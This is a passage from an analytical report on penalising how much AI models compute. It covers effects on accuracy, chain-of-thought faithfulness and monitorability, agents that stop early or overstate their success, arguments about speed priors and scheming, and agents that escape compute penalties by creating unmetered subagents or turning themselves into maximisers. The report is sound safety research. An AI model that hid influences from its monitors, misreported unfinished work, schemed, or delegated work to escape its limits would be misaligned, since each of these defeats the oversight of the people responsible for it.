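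In Aggarwal and Welleck's results, the model's accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of answer length, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. This could mean that answers get gradually worse as the budget shrinks, or that each problem has a minimum length below which the model fails. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, ten need 500 tokens, ten need 1,000, ten need 2,000 and ten need 4,000, and the model can't solve the rest. Its accuracy would rise by ten points with each doubling, from 10% to 40%, even though no answer is ever partly right. Coding tests don't help much in telling these explanations apart, because they usually count a program as correct only if it passes every check.

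A task with graded scores could show whether a model has learned to settle for adequate answers or only to leave out wasted computation. Researchers could reward a model for each kilometre it saves on a delivery round, penalise it for each token it uses, and raise the penalty step by step. If the model learned to settle for adequate plans, the rounds would lengthen gradually, from 100 km to 103 and then 110. If it only learned to leave out waste, the rounds would stay near 100 km until the penalty was too high for any planning, then jump to 160 km, the length of the unplanned round. Even if plan quality declined gradually, researchers would need to check how the problem's difficulty changes with the target, since on some problems, such as MAX-3SAT, a slightly lower target can suddenly be much easier to reach.

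The studies above leave this open. Peng and colleagues used tasks whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, and they say that open-ended writing remains to be explored. Hu and colleagues say their method's effect on open-ended questions is hard to assess. Kalayci and colleagues' stopping rule worked with graded scores, but a separate program applied it, so it doesn't show what a length penalty would teach a model.

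The models are also small. Apart from Naver's, the ones described here have at most 7 billion parameters, and Ling and colleagues say they have not tested their method on anything larger. As α rose from 1 to 20, their 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 83.2% to 77.5%, while the 7B model's had already dropped to 78.9% at 10. The same penalty can therefore reduce accuracy gradually in one model and suddenly in another, so a designer would have to find the safe range again for each new model.

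## What does a model leave out when it is rewarded for thinking less?

A length penalty is the same for every token, whatever the token is for. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a 50-token check increases the total reward only if it raises the model's chance of a correct answer by more than about half a percentage point. Repeating a step that was already right doesn't improve that chance, so training should remove the repetition, as researchers intend. But training could also remove a sentence in which the model mentions that it followed a colleague's opinion, because that sentence doesn't make the answer more correct either. People who read the model's reasoning to supervise it would then lose that information.

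### Predicting a model from its reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 2,223 competition mathematics problems using three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off answers at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens but doesn't reward making them shorter than that. L1, Aggarwal and Welleck's method, trains the model to match a length given in the prompt. The third, a group length penalty, rewards an answer for being shorter than the model's other answers to the same problem, but only if it is correct.

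The team first measured faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning describes the way the model really decides. Nobody can observe that directly, so they tested whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model. Three other language models acted as predictors. Each saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question, once without reading the reasoning and once after reading it. In six of the seven tasks the model judged a person from a description, for example whether a patient had diabetes. In the seventh it chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the reasoning removes:

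faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Before training, the predictors were right about Olmo3-7B 64.2% of the time without seeing its reasoning and 77.9% of the time with it. The reasoning therefore removed 13.7 of the 35.8 points of error, a score of 38.4%. The table shows this score for every setting, with the model's consistency in brackets. Consistency is how often the model gave its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

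| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% (90.9%) | 32.7% (89.1%) | 38.4% (91.9%) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% (91.3%) | 29.0% (87.9%) | 38.5% (91.5%) |
| Group length penalty | 33.1% (90.9%) | 23.0% (84.9%) | 29.7% (88.8%) |
| L1, target of 512 tokens | 30.6% (89.4%) | 24.6% (88.0%) | 21.5% (84.7%) |
| L1, target of 1,000 | 26.4% (89.3%) | 24.3% (87.1%) | 21.3% (84.4%) |
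| L1, target of 3,000 | 25.3% (87.8%) | 26.4% (86.2%) | 20.3% (83.2%) |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but eight of those 11 were L1 models at different target lengths. With the other two methods, it fell significantly in three of the six settings. The group length penalty raised faithfulness on Qwen3-8B while shortening the reasoning by 65%.

Most of the loss in faithfulness came from the models answering less consistently, rather than from missing text. If a model answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, no explanation can make its answers fully predictable. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at 0.46 with the change in length.

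Before training, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in only 1% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it diagnosed diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Glucose still appeared in its reasoning as the main factor for prediabetic patients, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

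Less thinking can't be the whole explanation, because all three L1 models were least consistent at the longest target. L1 also damaged Olmo3-7B more generally, cutting its MATH500 accuracy from 92% to about 70% at every target. The study had no control models trained without pressure on length, so some of the inconsistency may come from the training itself.

Training did make the text worse in one respect. When changing a detail changed the model's answer, even the original models' reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. The reasoning is therefore less useful after training to someone who wants to find out which detail would have changed the decision.

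### Noticing an outside influence

The same study also measured monitorability, meaning whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that something in the prompt swayed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted two kinds of cue. In one test, the model learned the user's own views, from a summary or from material such as emails, and might adjust its advice to match. In the other, a medical question came with a sentence naming a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. The score runs from 0 to 1:

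score = detection rate × √(clearance rate without the cue × clearance rate with it)

A clearance rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that the monitor correctly leaves alone. The detection rate allows for cued answers that the model would have given anyway. If a cue raises the share of cued answers from 20% to 60%, the cue accounts for about two thirds of them. A monitor that flags half of all cued answers has a detection rate of 0.5/0.67, or 0.75. With clearance rates of 0.9, it would score about 0.68.

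Advice that leaned towards the user stayed visible. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even though some reasoning was 70% shorter. Even the shortest examples began by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

The medical cues were harder to detect after heavy shortening. Scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered them by more than 0.2 on all three models, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The length of the reasoning relative to the original model's predicted the drop better than its absolute length did. Olmo3-7B, trained with L1 at the 512-token target, wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

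The cue's influence became harder to see in two ways. With Qwen3-8B at the 512-token target, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on clinical grounds. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Some models also followed the medical cues more often after training, but none became noticeably more inclined to agree with the user.

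Earlier results are mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Matt MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Max Kaufmann and colleagues predicted in 2026 that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks. None of the new results cover agents that work through many steps. The standard test for hidden side tasks in such work was too hard even for the 32-billion-parameter models the team tried.

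### Refusals, facts and self-checks

The limited evidence on refusals doesn't show a simple link between how long a model reasons and how easily it can be tricked into helping with something harmful. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) gave one model 100 harmful instructions and found that its refusals became less reliable when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer than it naturally would. But *REFLECTOR* (2026) trained a model to reflect at each step, which made it more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Other models that reasoned well about mathematics remained highly vulnerable.

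The content of the reasoning may matter more for safety than its length. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports safety gains from a method that barely changed the length of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning on competition mathematics, from 12,634 tokens to 12,549. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that its examples of safe reasoning were much shorter than its ordinary ones, so a moderate penalty on length may remove little from safe reasoning.

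This evidence is indirect, because the experiments changed the prompt or the safety training, not a penalty on length. Even a direct test would need a control trained on the same material without the penalty, because that material may itself weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that reason themselves out of refusing after ordinary training in mathematics or code, the same material researchers use to teach brevity. Developers can also reward safety and brevity together. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a way to do this by adding a safety score to L1's penalty for missing the target length.

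Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested factual questions with MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Qwen3-4B scored 87% before training, 86% after ThinkPrune, 85% with the group length penalty and 79% with L1's 512-token target. Olmo3-7B scored 81% before training and 80%, 77% and 70% with the same three methods. Accuracy on factual questions therefore falls little with mild shortening and noticeably with severe shortening, much as it does in mathematics.

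Training a model to think less most visibly reduces its self-checking. *ExpThink* (2026) counted hesitation words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Its training removed 78.8% of them while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%, so most of that hesitation evidently wasn't helping. Counting words is a rough measure, since a model can check a step without writing "wait".

A model rewarded for thinking less can drop useful checks and keep less useful ones. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained to be brief had dropped alternative ways of solving a problem but still stopped to reconfirm steps that were already right. Solving a problem a second way can expose a mistake that rereading the first solution misses.

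*R1-Compress* (2025) gives some evidence that the checks a model keeps when its reasoning is shortened matter. It compared ways of training a model on shortened reasoning, and its own method kept six more reflection steps on average than CoT-Valve. With a 14-billion-parameter model, its method scored 84.8% on MATH500 using 3,369 tokens, while CoT-Valve scored 77.4% using 3,733. The methods also differ in other ways, so the extra checks may not explain the whole gap.

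A better approach might be to teach a model when a check is worthwhile. *VeriThinker* (2025) trained models to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, without directly training them to write less. Afterwards, the models rechecked correct steps much less often and incorrect steps slightly more often.

### Agents that stop early

People call an agent lazy when it stops before the job is finished or reports work it hasn't done. Sometimes the cause is known. In 2026 Anthropic traced six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes in the product, while the underlying model stayed the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because the screen seemed to freeze while the model thought for a long time. A bug later that month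 repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. LeadDev reports that in April an instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls.

Anthropic says that this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt code quality, and it withdrew the instruction after four days. At first, its own tests didn't reproduce the users' problems. The lower effort setting and the word limit restricted how much the model wrote or thought, and both made the product worse, but neither was a penalty in training. To a user, the bug might look like the same laziness, but it was neither a penalty nor a limit.

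Agents also leave work unfinished in cases where nobody has established the cause. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was given a whole research task but only wrote down a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction and stopped after about 65 seconds, without running an experiment. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false claims in agents' reports and found that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated success. The largest group, 110 claims, presented incomplete work as complete.

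Many of these agents hadn't saved themselves much work. One merged the changes it had been asked for, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported that it was done. *SHIELDA* (2025) attributes early stopping to judgements based on partial signs of success, which fits this case better than an aversion to effort. Agents also fail in other ways. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), where agents had to output a marker when they finished, 1.6% of runs ended with a premature claim of completion and 22.7% ended without the marker.

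False reports would still be a serious problem for the 2015 proposal. Suppose the delivery agent follows the fewest-cycles rule, and its target is for the owner to accept that the round has been planned. Planning a rough round takes 2 units of computation. Announcing that the round is ready might take only 1, so if the owner doesn't check, the rule favours announcing it without planning it. A penalty on computation therefore makes it more important to measure the result independently of the agent's report.

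### Could pressure for speed select against scheming?

Some AI safety researchers hope that rewarding a model for thinking less could remove reasoning they fear, as well as reasoning people would like to keep. A scheming model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. This takes some thinking that an honest model can skip, so training that favours fast models might favour honest ones. The argument is theoretical, and its figures are assumed, not measured.

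*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning a schemer has to do. It has to work out that behaving well in training serves its hidden goal. It has to keep checking whether the moment to escape or take over has come, even though people may set traps for it. If it also sabotages work in the meantime, it has to plan the sabotage and the cover stories. A schemer can skip the sabotage, but then it may end up helping the people trying to control it.

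Scheming may also save parameters. Almost any long-term goal can give a model a reason to scheme, so training could settle on one that is simpler to represent than the goal its developers intended. Carlsmith roughly compares this saving with the extra computation that scheming requires. If a scheming model has 10,000 steps for each input and uses ten of them to decide to behave well, scheming takes 0.1% of its computation. If representing the intended goal takes a million of the model's trillion parameters, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of them. Training would then favour the honest model unless saving a given percentage of parameters mattered more than 1,000 times as much as saving the same percentage of computation.

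Carlsmith calls this calculation "very initial and hazy" and accepts that both differences could disappear in the noise of training. With a length penalty, 0.1% of a 2,000-token answer is two tokens, while answers to the same question often differ by hundreds. The penalty also applies to the extra reasoning involved in scheming only if the model does that reasoning in text.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised further problems in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). A speed prior is a tendency to select models that compute less. Pressure for speed alone favours a giant table of memorised answers, so training also has to favour simplicity. Nobody knows whether the right balance of the two would still select the honest model. Memory also weakens the argument, because a schemer could store the conclusion that it should behave well instead of working it out each time. *The Speed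 + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) is more hopeful about finding a suitable balance, but it also says that the argument fails for a model that carries memories from one training episode to the next.

A more basic objection is that the fastest model might be deceptive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a "daemon", a part that predicts well only as long as this serves its own ends. The smallest circuit is the network that performs the task with the fewest simple logical operations.

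In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit able to perform a set of tasks could be deceptive. He supposed that for some varied set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by learning a strategy for each task and then using it. Searching for the fastest strategy would take too much computation, so the circuit searches for one that is easy to find. If the easiest strategy to find is deceptive on even one task, the circuit behaves deceptively on that task. This can happen because the pressure for speed applies to the circuit itself and not to the strategies it learns.

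The proof depends on both suppositions. One commenter doubted that the fastest program would learn anything, since the pressure that removes deception should also remove the search and leave only its result. Hubinger replied that with enough different tasks, storing every result would take more computation than learning. Another commenter pointed out that the same proof works for any property, so the conclusion depends on whether such tasks exist.

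Hubinger ended up sceptical that a speed prior could solve the problem by itself, though he thought favouring speed more would probably increase safety. He also warned about what a fast model fails to learn, using the example of a model that predicts how balls bounce around in a box. During training, the balls hit only their near neighbours, so the fast solution is to check only neighbours for collisions. This works until the balls start to mix. If a safety check never affects the result in training, strong pressure for speed could remove it in the same way.

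## Can an agent escape the charge by creating a subagent?

An agent that loses points only for its own computation can often score higher by getting another system to compute for it. The reply about subagents in the 2015 exchange contains this objection in one sentence. Armstrong's post *Unoptimised vs antioptimised* had already listed creating a subagent as one of the minor actions that can trigger optimisation on a huge scale. Five months later he set out the general argument in *The subagent problem is really hard*.

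An AI told to achieve X within a limited number of computing cycles can comply by creating a subagent that pursues X with no such limit, as long as creating it stays within the original limit. Armstrong pointed out that a restriction on energy fails in the same way, and that an AI confined to one computer could stay there while it planned to create an unconfined copy of itself. Switching off the original AI achieves little once the subagent exists. Even an AI whose goal is to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents too.

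In the delivery example, suppose the depot has a second computer that nobody meters. The van's agent can use 20 units of its own computation to start a route planner there, and the second computer then does the 500 units of careful planning.

| Rule | Best the agent can do alone | Delegating the careful round | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 units | 50 points | over the cap | plans the round itself |
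| Cap of 100 units | 50 points | 60 points | delegates |
| Price of 0.01 points per unit | 55 points | 59.8 points | delegates |
| Price of 0.05 points per unit | 49.9 points | 59 points | delegates |
| Fewest cycles, target of 45 points | 2 units | 20 units | plans the round itself |
| Fewest cycles, target of 55 points | 500 units | 20 units | delegates |

Without the second computer, a cap of 100 units or a penalty of 0.05 points per unit made the agent choose the rough round. With it, the agent gets the careful round under both rules, and total computation rises from 2 units to 520. A penalty above about 0.56 points per unit would make the agent choose the rough round again, because starting the other planner takes ten times as much of the agent's own computation as planning roughly. If starting it took a single unit, the agent would delegate in every row of the table.

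### Satisficers that create or become maximisers

A satisficer can reach its target by creating a maximiser, or by turning itself into one. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this is often the easy way. His argument rests on an inequality, where E is the expected value and U the utility that the agent is trying to bring up to its target:

E(U, if some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)

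A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility. An otherwise identical satisficer sometimes takes a different one, so on average it cannot do better than the maximiser. Armstrong allowed one exception, for a world in which other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. If the satisficer's own strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it may be easier for the satisficer to become a maximiser, which then works out the strategy.

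The inequality shows that a maximiser would meet the target whenever the satisficer would but, as several readers objected, it doesn't show that the satisficer has any reason to change. One of them, BruceyB, gave an example in which changing is the only way to succeed. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected utility of 9 paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses.

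Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected utility before the toss is therefore (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, so its expected utility would be (8 + 10)/2, or 9. So Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the show starts.

Whether the example works depends on which kind of satisficer Sally is. A ceiling satisficer that gets no utility from a tenth paperclip expects 8.5 whatever it does, so it has nothing to gain by changing. An agent that chooses a complete strategy before the show can decide to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. It then behaves exactly as a maximiser would in this example, although it could still pick a lazier strategy when several reach the target. After an exchange with one critic, Armstrong concluded that they agreed about how each kind of agent behaves and disagreed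 only about which to call a satisficer.

The argument does apply to the agent that only needs its expected utility to pass a set level. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) returns to the argument and explains why the change from satisficer to maximiser goes in one direction. If a satisficer of this kind accepts a policy, it also accepts every policy with a higher expected utility, including the maximising one. A maximiser accepts only the best policies, so it will not usually turn into a satisficer. LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* page calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also of others. A satisficer may not even need to build a whole agent to start maximising, because many steps in a computation produce a ranked list of options, and taking the top one is as easy as taking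 any other good one.

Armstrong's 2017 post also describes an agent that rejects expected utilities that are too high. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 10 and the agent must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. It can't choose a policy certain to reach 10, but it can toss a coin, build a powerful maximiser on heads and do nothing on tails, which gives an expected utility of 5. Armstrong acknowledged that his design allows such mixtures. He also told a commenter that it was highly unstable and would usually rewrite itself into something else.

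In 2011, one reader preferred to reserve "satisficer" for an agent that counts its own optimising as a loss and stops when the next step would lose more than it gains. The ticket buyer from the earlier model is such an agent. It has no reason to search harder itself, since it would pay for each extra draw, but it has a reason to let something else draw instead.

### How cheap delegation has to be

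Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* mentions that an agent might avoid a penalty on thinking by delegating to a subagent, but does not work out when this would benefit the agent. The calculation below extends the ticket model and is original to this report.

An agent that pays c for each ticket, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, does best to stop at 1 − √(2c), which is also the net gain it expects from the whole search. Suppose it can instead build a subagent in m steps, paying c for each, and that the subagent then draws tickets without costing the agent anything. The subagent can go on until it finds a ticket worth nearly 1, so the agent's net gain is close to 1 − mc. Delegation pays when

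1 − mc > 1 − √(2c), or mc < √(2c)

The agent's own search would take n = 1/√(2c) draws on average. Dividing both sides of the condition by c gives

m < √(2c)/c = 2n

The agent therefore does better by delegating if building the subagent takes fewer than twice as many steps as its own search would. The factor is two because delegating avoids two equal losses that the agent incurs when it searches for itself. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, its five draws reduce its score by 0.1 on average, and the plan it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, 0.1 less than the best plan.

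| Price per step | Own draws, on average | Net gain from own search | Delegation pays below | Net gain if delegation takes one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.8 | 10 steps | 0.98 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.9 | 20 steps | 0.995 |
| 0.00005 | 100 | 0.99 | 200 steps | 0.99995 |

Raising the charge per step reduces the number of steps worth spending on a subagent, from 200 in the bottom row to 10 in the top row. This gives some protection against an agent that would have to design a subagent from scratch, but none if a suitable program already exists and the agent can start it with a single call. That call is still worthwhile at charges high enough to stop the agent from thinking at all. At 0.6 per step, the agent would not draw even one ticket, but it would gain 0.4 by delegating in one step. The call stops being worthwhile only when the charge exceeds 1 per step.

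Higher stakes make delegation worth more effort. If every ticket's payoff is K times as large, the agent's own search takes √K times as many draws, and the limit on m grows by the same factor. With a penalty of 0.02, making payoffs 10,000 times as large raises the limit from 10 steps to 1,000.

Reusing the subagent has an even stronger effect. If an agent plans only one delivery round, the savings from that round must make up for the whole penalty for building the subagent. If the subagent can plan a round every day for a year without further help, the agent can spread that penalty over 365 rounds. With a penalty of 0.02, delegation is then worthwhile if building the subagent takes fewer than 3,650 steps. A penalty that deters delegation for a single task may therefore fail to deter an agent that will perform many tasks.

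The model may overstate the benefit of delegation because it assumes that the subagent always finds an excellent plan, hands it over, and uses computation that doesn't count towards the agent's charge. It also assumes that the agent chooses by comparing expected gains, but an agent that has only learned a habit of thinking briefly might never make that comparison.

### Would a lazy agent stop before it thought of delegating?

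Kinniment suggested that even a badly specified penalty might give some protection against delegation. Until the agent delegates, the penalty still applies to every step of its thinking, so it does best to take the first plan that is good enough. If many ordinary plans are good enough, the agent will probably settle on one before it thinks of delegating.

In the ticket model, suppose that one plan in 1,000 is to delegate, that this plan always passes the threshold, and that the agent doesn't know about it in advance. At a ticket price of 0.02 the threshold is 0.8, so about 200 ordinary plans in every 1,000 pass. The agent takes the first plan that passes, so the chance that it delegates is about 1 in 201, or 0.5%. At a ticket price of 0.005, about 100 ordinary plans pass and the chance is 1%. At 0.00005, only about ten pass and the chance is 9%. In this model, a higher ticket price makes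 the agent less likely to escape the penalty by delegating, because more ordinary plans are good enough.

Kinniment also described how this protection could fail. If the agent has the same small chance p of escaping at every step, the chance that it has escaped by step t is

1 − (1 − p)^t

which approaches certainty as t grows. With p at 0.001, the chance is about 10% after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 steps requires a p of about one in 100,000.

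After an escape, the agent's computation no longer counts against it, so it has no reason to settle for a good-enough plan, and from the next step on it searches as hard as any other maximiser. A partial escape can make a further escape more likely. If delegating some of its work lowered the agent's effective penalty from 0.02 to 0.005, the chance of choosing the delegation plan at each decision would double from 0.5% to 1%. Kinniment warned that an agent's behaviour might therefore change abruptly when a designer adjusts the penalty, or when the agent revises its view of what various actions would achieve. As remedies, Kinniment listed a very low chance of escape per step, a limited number of steps, or some additional safeguard, but did not expect a straightforward version to work in real agents.

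An agent that knows delegation is possible can search for a way to delegate instead of waiting to find one by chance. If one plan in 1,000 is suitable, the search takes 1,000 draws on average, and a charge of 0.02 points per draw adds up to 20 points. Delegation saves the agent 0.2 points on each later round, so the search is worthwhile if the agent expects more than about 100 further rounds. Self-protection is therefore most plausible for an agent that does a few short tasks and knows little about its own situation, which isn't the kind of agent that people worry about most.

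The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different design, the quantiliser, which limits the chance of delegation directly. It picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the plans that some ordinary baseline would produce. *Mild Optimization* explains that a quantiliser is not indifferent between building a maximiser and meeting its goal in other ways. If one baseline plan in a million involves building a maximiser, choosing from the top 1% can raise that share by a factor of 100 at most, to one in 10,000. But the chance still accumulates, to nearly 10% over 1,000 independent choices. Building maximisers also has to be rare in the baseline. If people ordinarily get something done by handing it to a powerful program, a quantiliser will often do the same.

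### Copies and misaligned subagents

The easiest subagent for an artificial agent to make is an exact copy of itself, which has the same penalty. To remove the penalty from a copy while keeping its abilities, the agent might have to alter parameters it doesn't understand or set up a new round of training. People could watch for that more easily than for a copied file.

A copy of the agent inherits the penalty, but that penalty lowers the copy's score, not the original's. A commenter on Kinniment's post noted that an agent's desire to think efficiently need not extend to the agents it makes. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, a copy stops at the first plan worth at least 0.8, so the plan it hands over is worth 0.9 on average. The original scores 0.9 minus the penalty for making the copy, which is more than it would score by searching itself if copying takes fewer than five steps. If the subagent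 had no penalty, the limit would be ten steps.

The copy has the same reason to pass the work on to another copy, and if every copy did so, none of them would ever plan a round. An agent that foresees this may do the work itself, or it could make copies that cannot copy themselves. If it could start nine of these with a single step, the best of their nine plans would be worth 0.98 on average. Each copy would draw about five tickets, as the original would have, so the group would draw about 45.

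An agent that wants an unrestricted subagent has to get it to pursue the right goal, which is the same problem people have with AI. A commenter on *The subagent problem is really hard* pointed out that humans are powerful minds and have so far found it very hard to build subagents that want what they want. Another answered that humans would be much better at it if they could copy their brains and modify them at will. Someone suggested keeping the AI away from its own source code, perhaps by running it on specialised hardware. The reply was that this is possible but adds another point of failure, since the AI might learn about itself by watching how it runs. A world that has built one AI will also be full of tools for building others.

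The ticket model gives a rough idea of how much this problem would deter an agent. Suppose that delegating takes one step, and that the subagent delivers a plan worth 1 with probability s and otherwise the agent gets nothing. If c is the penalty per step, the agent does better by delegating than by thinking for itself when s is greater than 1 − √(2c) + c. With a penalty of 0.00005, the subagent has to succeed more than 99% of the time. This threshold falls to 90.5% with a penalty of 0.005 and to 82% with a penalty of 0.02. A heavier penalty on computation therefore makes the agent willing to rely on a less trustworthy subagent, because thinking for itself becomes less attractive.

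The agent would be more careful about delegating if a bad subagent could do it real damage. If failure lost it 10 points instead of scoring zero, then with computation charged at 0.02 it would delegate only to a subagent with a success rate above 98.4%. But the calculation includes only damage to the agent's own goal. A subagent that seized every traffic light in the city to get the parcels delivered would count as a complete success for the van's agent. The difficulty of aligning a subagent therefore protects other people only from failures that would also harm the agent's goal.

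### Would trained laziness last?

The argument so far assumes that a designer has given the agent a penalty on computation as part of its goal. Developers might instead train an AI until it behaves lazily. The If Anyone Builds It page on robust laziness predicts that this would not last, partly because of a version of the subagent argument. A person who hates work seems safe until they get a reasonable chance to create a much harder-working servant who will do everything for them from then on. Even a person who doesn't hate work, and just does whatever gets the job done, may find building the servant about as easy as doing the job.

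*Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter page on the book's website, says that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium". A lazy AI would not object to building an energetic one, or to making itself less lazy, if doing so took little effort.

Like the delegation calculation, the servant story assumes that creating the servant takes little effort compared with the work it saves, and that the lazy person dislikes only their own effort. Someone who disliked anyone working hard would not want the servant. Yudkowsky and Soares accept on their website that such a disposition is conceivable, since they describe a deep fix that would keep an AI from ever wanting to build a non-lazy one. They doubt that gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a model's parameters in training, would reliably find that fix. Training could produce a model that talks about not wanting to do too much and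 turns down some invitations to build a servant, but this would be weak evidence about what the model would do once it had become much more capable and begun to modify itself.

Laziness is also different from having modest wants. The authors describe asking people who say they have no great ambitions to imagine a friendly genie that grants wishes and honestly lists the side effects. Could such a person really not be persuaded to wipe out malaria? The authors suggest that many people leave the world alone because changing it is hard. As an agent gets smarter, the same small effort achieves more, so the same level of laziness restrains it less. In the ticket model, this is the case where payoffs rise and the price of a step stays the same.

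*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* makes the related argument that a mixture of wants can be satisfied only if every one of them can. People stop caring about oxygen when they have enough, but they usually want other things without limit. An AI with many strange preferences will have a use for all the resources it can get if just one preference is never quite satisfied, or if it is never certain of having achieved one of its goals.

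A penalty on effort partly solves this problem, because it deters the agent from pursuing small preferences only when it must deal with them one at a time. Suppose a leftover preference is worth 0.001 to the agent and each step carries a penalty of 0.02. The agent does best to leave that preference unsatisfied. But if it has 1,000 such preferences, together they are worth 1, fifty times the penalty for a single step. If one step is enough to start a subagent that pursues them all, the agent has good reason to take it.

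*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hopeful about AIs with limited wants. It argues that some unintended preferences would take little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them makes a cooperative situation needlessly adversarial. It therefore recommends that developers consider giving the AI what it wants as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously, provided that this doesn't make the AI less useful or substantially risk making it more ambitious.

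An arrangement like this could make delegation less tempting. Suppose successful delegation brings the agent 1, each step carries a penalty of 0.02, delegating takes one step, and an agent caught delegating ends up with nothing. If the agent would otherwise net 0.8 by searching for itself, it does best to delegate unless the chance of being caught is above 18%. If the developers already give it 0.9 for no effort, a chance above 8% is enough to deter it. But this works only when the agent has little more to gain. If delegation could bring it 100 instead of 1, the chance would have to be above 99%.

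## Do present AI systems move their computation to where it is not counted?

Present AI systems do a lot of computation that a simple count would miss, mostly because developers designed them to. Models have also tampered with measurements of running time, and some have moved their reasoning out of the part of a reply where it lowers their reward. It is less clear whether any would hand work to a subagent because their own computation is penalised, as predicted in the 2015 objection.

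### Subagents that developers build in

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a research task and starts several subagents that search in parallel. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. Adding subagents therefore nearly quadruples an agent's token use.

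Using more computation was part of the purpose. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so adding subagents lets the system handle more. On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent with subagents did 90.2% better than the same model working alone. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Running searches in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

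This account gives no evidence that the lead agent delegates to spare itself work. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic found that agents were bad at judging how much effort a task needed, so its engineers wrote rules into the instructions. Under these rules, simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research may get more than ten subagents.

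The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further and trained a model to delegate. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a main agent that learns by reinforcement learning when to split up a task, and subagents that stay fixed during the training. Its reward has three parts:

reward = quality of the result + w₁ × bonus for starting subagents + w₂ × share of subtasks finished

Moonshot added the first bonus because the main agent could otherwise settle into doing everything itself. The agent could earn that bonus by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot added the second bonus to prevent this. The weights of both bonuses shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the result is rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce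 the training.

### The longest chain or the total work

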